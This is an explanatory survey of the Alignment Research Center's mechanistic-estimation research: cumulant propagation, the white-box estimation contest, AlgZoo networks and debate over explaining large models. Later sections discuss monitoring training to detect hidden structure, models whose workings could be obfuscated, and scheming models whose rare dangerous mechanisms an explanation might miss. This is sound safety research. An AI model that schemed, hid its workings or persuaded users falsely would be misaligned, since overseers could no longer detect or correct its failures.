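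To meet the tolerance, the algorithm picks the smallest K for which 1/n^K is at most ε², since tracking orders up to K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/n^K. At a width of 256, K = 1 gives a mean squared error of 1/256, which sampling would need 256 runs to reach. Matching K = 2 would take about 65,000 runs, K = 3 about 17 million and K = 4 about 4.3 billion, again ignoring constants. The number of operations grows as n^(K+1), because there are n^K cumulants of order K and each takes about n operations to update.

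### Neurons paired with themselves

Cumulant propagation dates from 2022, but the Alignment Research Center says it found the details that make the method accurate only after it set out to beat sampling.

The most important detail concerns cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. Suppose two neurons each have mean 0 and variance 1 before the ReLU, and a covariance of ρ. Their covariance afterwards is a series that begins

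0.25ρ + 0.08ρ² + …

For two different neurons, ρ might be 1/16. The first term is then 0.0156 and the second only 0.0003, so the algorithm loses little accuracy by dropping the later terms. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, for which ρ is 1. The first term then gives 0.25, whereas the true variance after a ReLU is 0.34. Making the network wider does not reduce this error.

The algorithm therefore treats repeated neurons separately. It computes the average of a neuron's output and the average of its square, each a one-dimensional integral, and uses them to calculate the variance. For higher orders, it does the same with higher powers. When K is odd, it also tracks one extra number that summarises the largest cumulants of the next order. For K = 1, this number is the typical variance used in mean propagation.

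When ARC removed these two details as a test, the error levelled off as the network got wider instead of falling in proportion to 1/n^K, and the algorithm could no longer compete with sampling.

### The theorem

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* proves that the basic algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n²/ε², the same as sampling. A second version gives the same answer but stores the highest-order cumulants in a compressed form. When K is at least 3, this reduces the time to n/ε², up to a constant, so at large widths it is faster than sampling by a factor of n.

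The factor of n comes with several conditions:

- The number of hidden layers stays fixed while the width grows.
- The tolerance is strict enough that ε² is at most a constant times 1/n², but it can't shrink faster than every power of 1/n. With looser tolerances, the proof gives only a match with sampling.
- The neurons apply a polynomial function. ReLU isn't a polynomial, though ARC believes that with more effort the proof would extend to it.
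- The error is an average over random draws of the weights, so the estimate for a particular network can be much worse.

The theorem also hides constant factors, so it doesn't say how wide a network has to be before the algorithm wins.

### Experiments at width 256

ARC ran the algorithms on ReLU networks with widths of 4 to 256 and depths of 2 to 12 hidden layers. It measured the true averages by running each network about 17 billion times.

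In networks with a width of 256 and 4 hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute. For the same number of operations, their errors were usually 10 to 100 times smaller, and sometimes more than 100 times smaller. With 2 hidden layers, the advantage was around 1,000-fold. With 8 hidden layers, the algorithms did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Results were similar with two other activation functions, GELU and tanh.

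*Quasi-Monte Carlo* sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than chance would, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, but this didn't close the gap.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often did worse than sampling when measured by running time, although they still did better with 2 hidden layers. ARC's code spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, which it runs inefficiently in Python. The counts also leave out repeated work that a better program could avoid. For example, κ(X, Y, Z) and κ(Z, Y, X) are the same number, but ARC's code computes both. ARC expects that better code would make the running times consistent with the counts, but it hasn't written it.

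### Rare outputs

The advantage over sampling was larger for rare events. ARC replaced the last ReLU in the 4-layer networks with a function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output became a probability. It then compared cumulant propagation up to the third order with 5,695 random samples, which took a similar number of operations.

For events rarer than about 1 in 5,695, always answering zero gave a smaller error than sampling. Cumulant propagation was off by less than 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower (about 2 in a million), and it remained the best method until the probabilities were almost 10,000 times lower. For even rarer events, no method was much better than answering zero.

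Third-order cumulants matter so much here because they affect the tails of a distribution far more than its middle. A standard normal variable exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. Adding a third-order cumulant of 0.1 raises this probability by 44%, to about 0.0019, but changes the probability of exceeding 0 by about 1%.

ARC's other comparisons support this. One method estimated the mean and variance of the final neurons from samples and assumed a bell curve, which did better than answering zero. Adding third-order cumulants estimated from samples improved the results further, but calculating those cumulants from the weights worked better. ARC did not include importance sampling in its comparisons, although it had beaten the methods most similar to this one in Wu and Hilton's tests on trained transformers.

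### Training without data

An estimate computed from the weights changes smoothly as the weights change, so gradient descent can lower it. ARC calls this *mechanistic training* and tried it on a small problem. A fixed random network with a width of 16, the teacher, has to be imitated by a student with a width of 8. Both have 4 hidden layers. The loss is the average squared difference between an output of the teacher, A, and the matching output of the student, B:

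average of (A − B)² = (average of A − average of B)² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Covariance propagation can estimate every term on the right-hand side if it treats the two networks as one larger network with the same inputs. The student therefore learned without being run on any inputs. ARC calls this *mechanistic distillation*. For comparison, it trained another student in the ordinary way with 36 random inputs per step, which took about the same amount of computation.

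Mechanistic distillation worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. ARC suggests two reasons. First, the estimates are reliable only for random networks, and the student stops being random as it learns. Second, the errors in a mechanistic estimate tend to push the weights in the same direction at each step, while sampling errors vary between steps and partly cancel out over a training run.

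One reason ARC wants mechanistic training is to teach networks to avoid disasters too rare to show up in sampling, but the experiment didn't test whether it can do this.

### There is no low loss to explain

None of these results explains a low training loss, because a random network's loss is near chance, as the presumption of independence predicts. The loss falls well below chance only when training adds structure to the weights, and ARC designed this algorithm for weights without that structure.

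The theorem doesn't guarantee accuracy on trained networks either. Its guarantee covers only the average error over random weights, and trained weights are a very small share of those. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that random weights would almost never match the predictions of even a small trained language model. The algorithm could therefore be badly wrong about every such network without noticeably changing its average error.

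Training could produce structure that the algorithm would miss. Suppose ten neurons are each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and training has made an eleventh neuron equal to their product. Any ten of the eleven are independent of one another, so the relation does not affect any cumulant up to the tenth order. Tracking every eleventh-order cumulant in a layer of 256 neurons would take about 3 × 10²⁶ numbers. Ignoring high-order cumulants is safe in a random network because they are nearly always small, but training can make a few of them large.

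An explanation could solve this by identifying the one cumulant that matters. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspects that such advice, updated after each training step, could extend the method to trained networks. But the estimator for random networks receives no explanation, so its success is not evidence that trained networks have short explanations or that anyone could find them. ARC's Michael Winer, who co-wrote the paper, calls the algorithm one of the "crown jewels" of ARC's approach. He also writes that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem in which the estimator has to use structure that someone points out.

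### Deep and narrow networks

Even random networks must be much wider than they are deep for the method to work well. ARC conjectures that the error grows in proportion to (L/n)^K, and its experiments roughly agree. With K = 3, doubling the number of layers would make the error eight times larger. The error of sampling doesn't increase with depth. ARC thinks an algorithm without sampling could also avoid this increase, but doesn't have one.

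If depth grows in proportion to width, L/n stays the same, so the formula no longer guarantees any improvement as networks get bigger. Matching the performance of sampling in this case is an open problem.

For a network of fixed width, say 16 neurons per layer, sampling can eventually reach any desired accuracy, but tracking more cumulants may not. In ARC's experiments, raising K sometimes made the estimates for narrow networks worse. A commenter on Eric Neyman's 2025 post about this work noted that many of the series involved are *asymptotic*. The first few terms of such a series bring the total closer to the answer, but the total doesn't converge as more terms are added.

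The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also not solved the problem for weights that are correlated with each other or don't follow a bell curve. Its 2025 post lists convolutional networks and transformers with random weights as possible next steps, and describes recurrent networks as much harder. Recurrent networks apply the same weights repeatedly and can in principle carry out any computation, so interesting structure is much more likely to arise in them by chance. ARC thinks solving this case might be major progress towards solving the general one.

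### Random half-spaces

Before it turned to MLPs, ARC had matched sampling on the simpler problem of estimating the probability that a random point in n-dimensional space lies in all of k random *half-spaces*. Each half-space is defined by a random direction vᵢ and contains the points x on its side of a flat boundary through the origin, where vᵢ · x ≥ 0. The probability of lying in all k half-spaces is also the probability that k neurons in the first layer of a random network are all active.

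If the half-spaces were independent, the answer would be 1/2^k. But when two directions point roughly the same way, their half-spaces overlap more than independent ones would.

With two half-spaces, the correction is short enough to do by hand. Let h₁(x) be 1 inside the first half-space and 0 outside it, and define h₂ likewise. If v₁ and v₂ have length 1 and the coordinates of x follow standard bell curves, the straight-line function that best fits h₁ is

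1/2 + 0.399 (v₁ · x).

Multiplying this by h₂ and averaging over x gives 1/4 + (v₁ · v₂)/(2π). For directions 60 degrees apart, v₁ · v₂ is 1/2 and the estimate is 0.330. The true value is 1/3, and assuming independence would have given 0.25.

When there are more half-spaces, the algorithm multiplies them in one at a time. After each multiplication, it replaces the product with the best-fitting polynomial of degree d, to keep the formula from getting too long. At the end it calculates the polynomial's average exactly. To compete with sampling, d must be the largest whole number for which n^d is at most 1/ε². This rule is much like the one for choosing the order of cumulants.

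### Other random products

The Alignment Research Center later generalised the method to other averages of products, in which each factor depends on the random point x and its own random setting (the direction v, for half-spaces). The algorithm alternates between a *deduction* step, which multiplies in the next factor, and a *projection* step, which simplifies the result. Cumulant propagation has roughly the same form, with layers instead of factors.

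In ARC's method, the projection step keeps the parts of the current result that are most likely to affect the final average. Which parts these are depends on the factors still to come. The process that generated those factors is known, so the algorithm can work out in advance which kinds of function they tend to be correlated with. It then keeps the part of the current result that matches the most important of these functions and drops the rest.

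One application is counting the solutions of a random logic puzzle. Each clause in the puzzle combines three true-or-false variables, as in "A or not B or C", and rules out one of their eight combinations. If the clauses are presumed independent, a fraction (7/8)^k of all assignments satisfies k clauses. The true fraction differs when clauses share variables, and the algorithm estimates the difference.

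ARC reports that it roughly matches or beats sampling on half-spaces and on these puzzles, up to logarithmic factors. It is further behind on permanents of random tables of 0s and 1s. In 2025 it also listed permanents of tables of +1s and −1s as a success, but it later found that matching sampling on those is trivial.

The method depends on symmetry. ARC has no general solution for half-spaces whose directions come from a distribution in which some directions are more likely than others. It also hasn't solved the case in which a learning algorithm chooses the directions.

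### A public contest

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited others to improve on ARC's algorithms for random MLPs. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC wrote that it was confident its methods could be much better, particularly for deeper networks. Contestants can use any method, including sampling, but ARC expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. ARC encourages contestants to use language models.

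According to AIcrowd, each entry is a program that receives a network's weights and estimates the average output of every neuron after the ReLU. The ranking depends only on the last layer. For each network, the score is

mean squared error × max(0.5, operations used / operations allowed),

and lower is better. An entry can therefore halve its score by using half of its budget, but saving more than that earns nothing extra. If a program exceeds the budget, the grader replaces its estimates with zeros. The final ranking uses new networks that the contestants haven't seen.

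The warm-up round used 8-layer networks of width 256. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced that the first prize round would use 32 layers of the same width. The budget was 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations per network, enough to run each one about 65,000 times.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in that round tended to be variations on sampling, contrary to ARC's expectation.

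In one published example of such a variation, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, the participant skye_nygaard (2026) ran each network on a fixed set of inputs instead of random ones. The set is a *5-design*, which means that the average of any polynomial of degree 5 or less over these inputs exactly equals its average over the whole sphere. On the 50 public test networks, the mean squared error was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for ordinary sampling. The entry used less than its full budget, which increased its advantage from a factor of 2.7 to 4.2 in the adjusted score. The inputs are the same for every network, so choosing them requires no knowledge of the weights.

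There are probably better methods that nobody outside the contest knows about. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published methods, cites a contestant who looked through 1,405 graded entries and found 864 that beat their own entry. Almost none of the 864 came with a description.

The success of sampling fits ARC's conjecture about depth. The depth-to-width ratio L/n was 1/8 in this round, compared with 1/64 in the 4-layer networks on which cumulant propagation did well. For the second prize round, the organisers increased the width to 1,024 and reduced the depth to 16 layers to help methods like cumulant propagation, which brings the ratio back to 1/64.

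ARC's published algorithms still wouldn't be enough. By the paper's operation counts, the compressed version with K = 3 would take about 9 × 10¹² operations on a network of this size, four times the new budget of 2.2 × 10¹². Contestants who want to avoid sampling have to capture the third-order effects with fewer operations, or do without most of them.

The second round is open until 17 October 2026. AIcrowd was still re-running the first round's entries on unseen networks when the second round began, and it has not announced official results for either round.

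## 2025 to 2026: From random to trained networks

ARC's method for random networks ignores relations among large groups of neurons. Training can make some of these relations important, so the method can fail on trained networks. Since 2025, ARC has tried to explain some very small trained networks completely. It has also looked for a general method that works on a large network with a single trained layer.

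### AlgZoo

AlgZoo, which ARC released in January 2026, is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 weights. The transformers use attention without MLP layers, according to the source code of *candle-mi*, a library that can run AlgZoo's models. The networks perform four kinds of simple task. ARC has spent by far the most time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

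These networks read one number, x, at a time. Their hidden activations, h, start at zero, and each new number updates them by the rule

new h = ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x).

After the network reads the last number, a third matrix, W_oh, turns h into a score for each position in the list, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. With d hidden neurons and n numbers, the network has d² + d + nd weights.

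ARC aims to estimate mechanistically each network's accuracy on numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Training minimised a loss closely related to the error rate. ARC compares its estimates with those from sampling and uses surprise accounting to decide whether it fully understands a network.

An estimate for one network could be close by luck, so ARC makes many copies of the network with random noise added to the weights, as Gabriel Wu did in 2024, and averages the estimate's squared error over the copies. Training new networks from different random seeds would be a better test, but it would take more compute.

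### A network with ten weights

The simplest network that ARC works through has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁. It has to identify the second largest, which is the smaller of the two, and it gets this wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

ARC also built a version by hand that is always right. Its two neurons, A and B, have input weights of +1 and −1. After the network reads the first number, x₀, A equals x₀ if x₀ is positive, B equals −x₀ if x₀ is negative, and the other neuron is 0, so A − B equals x₀ in both cases. At the second step, A receives x₁ − x₀ and B receives x₀ − x₁, and the ReLU sets whichever is negative to zero. If x₁ is larger, only A is active, and it raises the score of the first position. If x₀ is larger, only B is active, and it raises the score of the second.

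The trained network's weights have the same signs but different sizes. ARC first rescales the neurons so that the input weights are exactly +1 and −1, which doesn't affect the answers. When x₀ is positive, the neurons then receive

A: x₁ − ax₀, B: cx₀ − x₁,

where a is at most 1 and c is at least 1. There are three cases:

- If x₁ is above cx₀, only A is active. Since c is at least 1, x₁ must be larger than x₀, so the network is right to choose the first position.
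- If x₁ is below ax₀, only B is active. Since a is at most 1, x₁ must be smaller than x₀, so the network is right to choose the second position.
- If x₁ is between ax₀ and cx₀, both neurons are active and push the scores in opposite directions. The answer depends on whether a₀x₀ or a₁x₁ is larger, where a₀ and a₁ are two positive numbers that one can calculate from the weights.

The same three cases arise when x₀ is negative, with the other two hidden weights in place of a and c. The six cases divide the plane of x₀ and x₁ into six regions, and in four of them the network can't be wrong. In the other two, it is wrong only in the thin wedge between the lines x₀ = x₁ and a₀x₀ = a₁x₁.

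ARC found that a₀ and a₁ differ by only about one part in 2,048 in both regions. A line whose slope is off by 1/2,048 is off by an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian, so the two wedges together take up 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is 2π radians and the inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate should be about 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. This calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to get as close.

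In its surprise accounting, ARC counts 10 bits for the signs of the weights, 4 for whether each hidden weight is larger or smaller than 1, 4 for comparing the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ in the four safe regions, and 11 for each of the two near-equalities. The total is about 40 bits. (The comparisons in the safe regions seem to follow from the sizes of the hidden weights, in which case 36 bits would be enough.) Training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal to get such a low error rate, so ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network. ARC is fairly comfortable saying it fully understands this network.

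### From 32 weights to 432

Checking every region is practical only for the tiniest networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. ARC's next network takes 3 numbers as input, has 4 hidden neurons and 32 weights, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries among the weights to reduce the number of checks, and produced two estimates of the network's accuracy. The estimates take different amounts of computation, and both are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than for the smaller one. It also used the analysis to build an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

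The next largest network that ARC has studied in depth has 16 hidden neurons and 432 weights, reads 10 numbers, and is 95.3% accurate. Each neuron can be on or off at each of the ten steps, which gives up to 2^160 combinations. Many of these can't occur, but there are still far too many to check, so ARC looked for neurons that compute something recognisable, as most interpretability researchers do.

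It found that neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far. To a good approximation, they follow the rules

new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄), new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄).

Suppose the list begins 0.5, −1, 1.2. After the first number, n₂ is 0 and n₄ is 0.5. After the second, they are 0.5 and 0, and after the third, 0.5 and 0.7. Their sum is always the largest number so far (or 0 if there have been no positive numbers), and n₄ is how much the latest number raised that sum.

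Three other neurons build on these two. Neuron 7 computes how far the latest number is below the maximum. Neuron 6 does the same with a maximum that leaves out the second-from-last number, and neuron 1 with a maximum that leaves out the third-from-last. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number (if it is positive). ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten of these "leave-one-out" maximums and is right 99% of the time.

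But the handmade network needs 22 hidden neurons, and the trained one has only 16. ARC's description covers five of those 16, and most of the other eleven have many strong connections that are harder to analyze. ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the handmade network. Its description of the five is also approximate, and ARC has not worked out how the small errors affect the answers. ARC therefore has no good mechanistic estimate of the 95.3%.

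ARC has made this network a public challenge. The task is to estimate its accuracy mechanistically, with an error no larger than that of sampling for the same computation. Sampling is hard to beat here because one run of the network takes only about 2,900 multiplications. Ten thousand runs take about 29 million, which is very little for a modern laptop, and would typically give an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy. ARC would consider matching this with a mechanistic estimate, for the same computation, a major research breakthrough. Cumulant propagation is unlikely to help much, since it works best on networks that are much wider than they are deep and don't reuse their weights.

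Several people have posted partial analyses. Martin Keane found that the network's accuracy rose to 100% when he set all but the two largest inputs to zero, so its mistakes must depend on the other eight numbers. He also noted that once we know which neurons are active at each step, the rest of the calculation is linear and much easier to analyse. Another commenter found that four neurons are close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared.

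These analyses rely partly on patterns observed by running the network. A mechanistic estimate would have to deduce those patterns from the weights. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate that meets the challenge.

Language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so ARC argues that anyone who hopes to fully understand a language model should first be able to explain these networks. ARC regards its manual analysis as a warm-up, because it wants an algorithm that finds such explanations.

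### A wide network with one trained layer

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) other line of work uses a much larger network in which only one layer is trained. As ARC described it in 2025, the network has n₀ inputs, each drawn from a bell curve, and a very wide hidden layer of n₁ neurons with random weights. A second layer of weights, v, combines the hidden neurons' outputs into a single number, f(x), and gradient descent trains v to fit some target. A final activation function turns f(x) into the network's output.

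The problem would be easy without the final function, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, whatever v is, and each hidden neuron's input follows an exact bell curve. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* notes that its algorithms are exact for networks with one hidden layer. But if the final function is a ReLU, the average output depends on the whole distribution of f(x).

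If v is random, the distribution of f(x) is close to a bell curve, but a trained v can make it very different. Suppose training has made f(x) almost equal to the product of four of the inputs, which is possible with enough hidden neurons and a suitable activation function. This product has a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a third-order cumulant of 0, like a standard bell curve. An estimator that tracks only these three cumulants would therefore estimate the average output after the ReLU as 0.40, but the true average is 0.20. The product's fourth-order cumulant is 78, whereas a bell curve's is 0.

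This is why ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here. For some choices of v, the high-order cumulants are the largest ones.

ARC instead approximates f as a polynomial in the inputs and sorts its terms by degree, using the Hermite expansion from its work on random networks. The degree-1 coefficients form a list of n₀ numbers, the degree-2 coefficients form an n₀ × n₀ table, and the degree-3 coefficients form an n₀ × n₀ × n₀ block. ARC calls these arrays ש-tensors, after the Hebrew letter shin.

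The cumulants of f follow from these arrays. For example, if f(x) = x₁x₂, the degree-2 table A has 1/2 in row 1, column 2 and in row 2, column 1, and 0 everywhere else. The variance of f comes from multiplying two copies of the table and adding up the results:

2 × (sum of A_ij A_ji over all i and j) = 2 × (1/4 + 1/4) = 1.

The fourth-order cumulant comes from four copies joined in a ring:

48 × (sum of A_ij A_jk A_kl A_li over all i, j, k and l) = 48 × (1/16 + 1/16) = 6.

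Arrays with three or more dimensions can be joined in many other ways. Each arrangement is called a *tensor network*, and a cumulant of f is in general an infinite sum over these networks.

In ARC's solution, the explanation π stores the arrays. They fit within the permitted length as long as the estimate has to match fewer than n₁ samples. With a million hidden neurons, π can hold about a million numbers, which is enough for the degree-3 array of a network with 100 inputs.

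ARC also believes that an algorithm can learn the arrays while gradient descent trains v. This seems plausible because f is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons, so every coefficient of f changes in proportion to the change in v. After each training step, the algorithm could add a small correction to the stored arrays instead of recalculating them.

The unsolved step in 2025 was adding up the tensor networks quickly enough. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the time limit allows the algorithm to approximate the sum by brute force. If the layer is large but not enormous, the algorithm would need efficient ways to calculate each arrangement and to identify those too small to matter. ARC reported substantial partial progress on this. Since then, ARC has published posts about AlgZoo, random networks and its estimation contest, but no solution to this problem.

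A solution might still be slower than sampling in practice, because the algorithm is likely to be complicated. It might also be faster, since ARC designed it for the worst possible v and a typical v could be easier. It would apply only to a narrow class of networks, and ARC would still have to extend it to deeper networks, to hidden layers about as wide as the input, to networks with more than one trained layer, and to inputs that don't follow a bell curve.

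### Updating the explanation with each training step

The stored arrays are a simple case of what the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants for every network, an explanation that an algorithm updates during training. ARC suspects that for deeper networks, the explanation could list the high-order cumulants that have become important, and the estimator would track them along with the usual low-order ones. After each gradient step, the algorithm would adjust the explanation to fit the new weights.

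ARC hasn't published an algorithm that does this for a network with several trained layers. The updates would have to be precise enough that small errors didn't build up over the many steps of training.

Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center described in 2026 how such explanations would fit into ARC's plan for making a powerful AI system safe:

1. Monitor training to detect structure as it appears in the weights.
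2. Turn this structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs to estimate something relevant to safety, such as the probability of a catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model to lower that estimate.

Winer thinks training must be monitored because the workings of a finished network could be hidden. Most cryptographers believe that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. This is a way of scrambling programs so that, if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell which one a scrambled version came from. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. An algorithm that had followed the training run could have recorded the structure before it became hidden.

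This could also help an estimator account for things a model has learned that people don't know. Suppose a model learns that a certain chemical would improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer. If the explanation gains this fact when the model does, the estimator can use it in estimating the probability of catastrophe. Some people have asked Winer whether this amounts to training a second model that is certain to be honest, and he thinks that is very loosely correct.

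### Trained weights as a random draw

The plan requires a format for the explanation. One idea from the Alignment Research Center is to describe a new probability distribution over weights, such that the trained weights look like an ordinary random draw from it. This distribution would have more structure than the one used to draw the initial weights.

For example, suppose a layer starts with 256 × 256 random weights, and training adds the product uᵢvⱼ to the weight in row i and column j. The layer has 65,536 weights, but only 512 numbers, the u's and v's, are needed to describe how their distribution has changed. The rest of each weight is still random noise. An estimator that is accurate on average for networks drawn from the new distribution should usually be accurate for this network too. Finding such a distribution would turn a problem about one unusual network into a problem about typical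 networks, and ARC has had some success with problems of that kind.

The idea resembles the computer science concept of *sophistication*. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A random string of a million bits has a complexity of about a million, even though it has no structure worth describing. Sophistication measures only the structure. Roughly, it is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set of strings in which the given one is typical. If a million-bit string is random except that 90% of its bits are 1s, its Kolmogorov complexity is about 469,000 bits, but its sophistication is tiny, because its only structure is the proportion of 1s.

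A very short description may be useless to an estimator. Winer's example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, without any training data. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights. But an estimator would have to repeat the entire training run to get the weights from this description. Winer suggests that the advice might need to be a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run.

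The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would also need estimators for the new distributions, and it has few. In 2025, ARC believed it had solved the problem for random half-spaces, apart from some details, under certain distributions that single out one direction.

The Alignment Research Center itself points out that the idea doesn't work exactly as stated. Its counterexample is a network that first computes a *one-way function* of its own weights, which is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. SHA-256 is believed to be one.

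Suppose a network's first layers apply SHA-256 to some of its weights, and its later layers use the 256-bit result as their settings. Someone tries about a million random choices of these weights and keeps one for which the first 20 bits of the result are all 0, because those zeros give a low loss. The weights themselves still look random, and describing them as a draw from a simple distribution would miss the reason for the low loss. The explanation should instead describe the result, which is easy to describe as 20 zeros followed by random bits.

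A general method would have to find which intermediate quantities contain the important structure, and they could be anywhere in the network. Following the training process might help, since in this example the search shows that the 20 zeros matter. Winer suspects a connection between watching a network's training and writing a short program that would produce the network, but says that ARC doesn't fully understand it.

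He describes much of this part of the agenda as "half-baked". He thinks a good example in a simple setting would be a huge win, and continued failure to find one would be a huge red flag.

### Real inputs and a training target

An estimator also needs a description of the inputs, which ARC allows it to learn from samples. Winer gives the example of a single input x that follows a bell curve with a known variance but an unknown mean. Someone with a limited number of samples of x could estimate the mean from them, then calculate the model's average output for a bell curve with that mean.

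Suppose x has a variance of 1 and a true mean of 0, and the model outputs 1 when x is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The true average output is 0.00135. Running the model on each sample and averaging the outputs takes about 70 times as many samples as estimating the mean of x first, for the same accuracy. But this advantage depends on knowing that x follows a bell curve. If it doesn't, the estimate could be wrong no matter how many samples there are. Winer thinks more complicated cases have become well-defined technical questions.

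The final step of the plan also needs a mathematical definition of good behaviour to use in training. Winer considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. He favours an AI that helps its users stay safe and learn about the world, and defers to their future selves on questions they can't yet answer. Training would have to reward the AI for improving the world rather than for persuading its users that the world had improved.

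Mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC's 2022 proposal for noticing when a good result has an abnormal cause, might help with this. But Winer can't say how it would work, and he doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. ARC has mostly set the proposal aside while it studies why models get a low loss.

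## 2025 to 2026: Can explanations be found for large models?

ARC's plan for large models depends on an algorithm that produces an explanation while the network trains, and nobody has built one for a network with several trained layers. David Matolcsi left ARC in January 2025 because he had become very sceptical that the plan could work, and he explained his reasons in detail later that year. He put the chance of full success at about 0%, while his former colleagues usually said 10% to 20%. Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director, has since answered many of the objections, partly by changing the plan.

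### Facts that a model learns from text

Given the word "Barack", GPT-2 predicts "Obama". A full account of why would include the 2008 election and everything that led up to it, but the network only needs to have learned that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". ARC calls a fact like this an *empirical regularity*. An explanation of the network can take it from the data without explaining it further.

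Much of a language model's low loss depends on facts of this kind. A commenter on ARC's 2025 post about its conjecture was worried about this and asked whether a compressed lookup table would count as an explanation. Eric Neyman answered that an explanation would learn such regularities just as the network does. The explanation therefore has to contain them, at least as far as the network relies on them.

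Matolcsi is concerned about how many such regularities an explanation may take as given. The test results also show that the model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to. If an explanation could take that as given too, it would contain nothing about why the model behaves nicely, and it would fit an honest model and a scheming one equally well.

In 2025, ARC's researchers expected to treat even some logical facts as brute facts, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. Christiano wrote in 2026 that this was alarming, because a model's truthfulness could be treated as a brute fact on the same grounds. ARC has since dropped the idea and now wants to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, taking facts as given only when they describe data from an unknown source. The rules of chess and the weights of two chess networks form a purely computational system. An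 estimator should therefore be able to work out how much losing a queen lowers one network's chance of beating the other, more accurately than someone could by playing out games.

The plan for a language model is to first learn facts about the text, keeping them as simple as possible. It then takes those facts as given and deduces the model's behaviour from them and the weights.

Christiano thinks good behaviour won't end up among the given facts because it would take too long to state. A tiny part of the weights is enough to store the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". But the statement that a particular model M always behaves nicely is about as complicated as M itself, because stating it requires describing M. To make it a fact about the data, one would have to suppose that the world generates situations at random and discards any in which M would misbehave. No learning algorithm that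 prefers simple hypotheses would settle on that hypothesis.

This argument is good as long as a simpler explanation exists. Christiano gives an example without one, in which someone picks a function f at random and lists pairs of x and f(x). The list has no shorter explanation, and a network that memorised it would have no further mechanism to find. He expects dangerous models to be different, because planning, memory and inference are internal machinery whose results can be deduced from smaller facts. Nobody has tested whether a search for explanations would distinguish the two kinds of network in practice. Christiano wants to postpone that test until ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings, and thinks it would then be quick.

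Many models also use outside tools. If a model solves problems with a Python interpreter, it succeeds partly because the interpreter works. ARC answered in 2025 that an explanation only has to contain as much information about the outside world as the model does. Matolcsi objected that this sounds like an explanation of why the model expects to succeed, whereas ARC wanted to explain why it actually succeeds.

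Christiano replied that the goal is still to explain the actual success, so the explanation has to include facts about the environment, such as a calculator giving correct results. A learning algorithm would find these facts by trying to predict the quantities that affect the model's loss. The model learned about the world only by lowering that loss, so Christiano expects the algorithm to capture at least everything the model could have learned. He admits this part of the plan has had less attention than the rest.

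Using a second network to turn random numbers into realistic inputs, instead of using real data, would make the whole question mathematical, but that network must be trained on real data, and explaining its behaviour raises the same problem. An ARC researcher who had hoped to put the issue off thought it over and told Matolcsi that he was basically right. Any model with realistic alignment problems will have learned from real data.

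### What the search might leave out

Matolcsi's other main argument is about what he calls *capacity allocation*. The search for an explanation has a limited budget, which ARC hoped to keep to a small percentage of the cost of training. He doubts that the search would spend it on the right things:

1. The search can't explain everything about a large model, so it needs a score for how much each piece of explanation is worth.
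2. If the score depends only on how well the explanation accounts for the model's performance, common patterns come first. A dangerous mechanism that hardly ever acts contributes almost nothing to performance, and the budget may run out before the search gets to it.
3. If the score rewards deeper explanations in general, the search may look for reasons that the model itself doesn't have. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. Gravity would explain both, and the search could use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory.
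4. The score therefore has to favour explanations of things the model itself understands. Matolcsi isn't sure that this means anything. At the time, ARC was studying small networks that find the second-largest number in a list, and he thought it made no sense to ask what such a network understands.

The imbalance in the second step can be very large. A fact about a common phrase might improve one prediction in 100,000 by 5 nats, which lowers the average loss by 0.00005 nats. A mechanism that improves one prediction in a billion by the same amount lowers the average loss by 0.000000005 nats, 10,000 times less.

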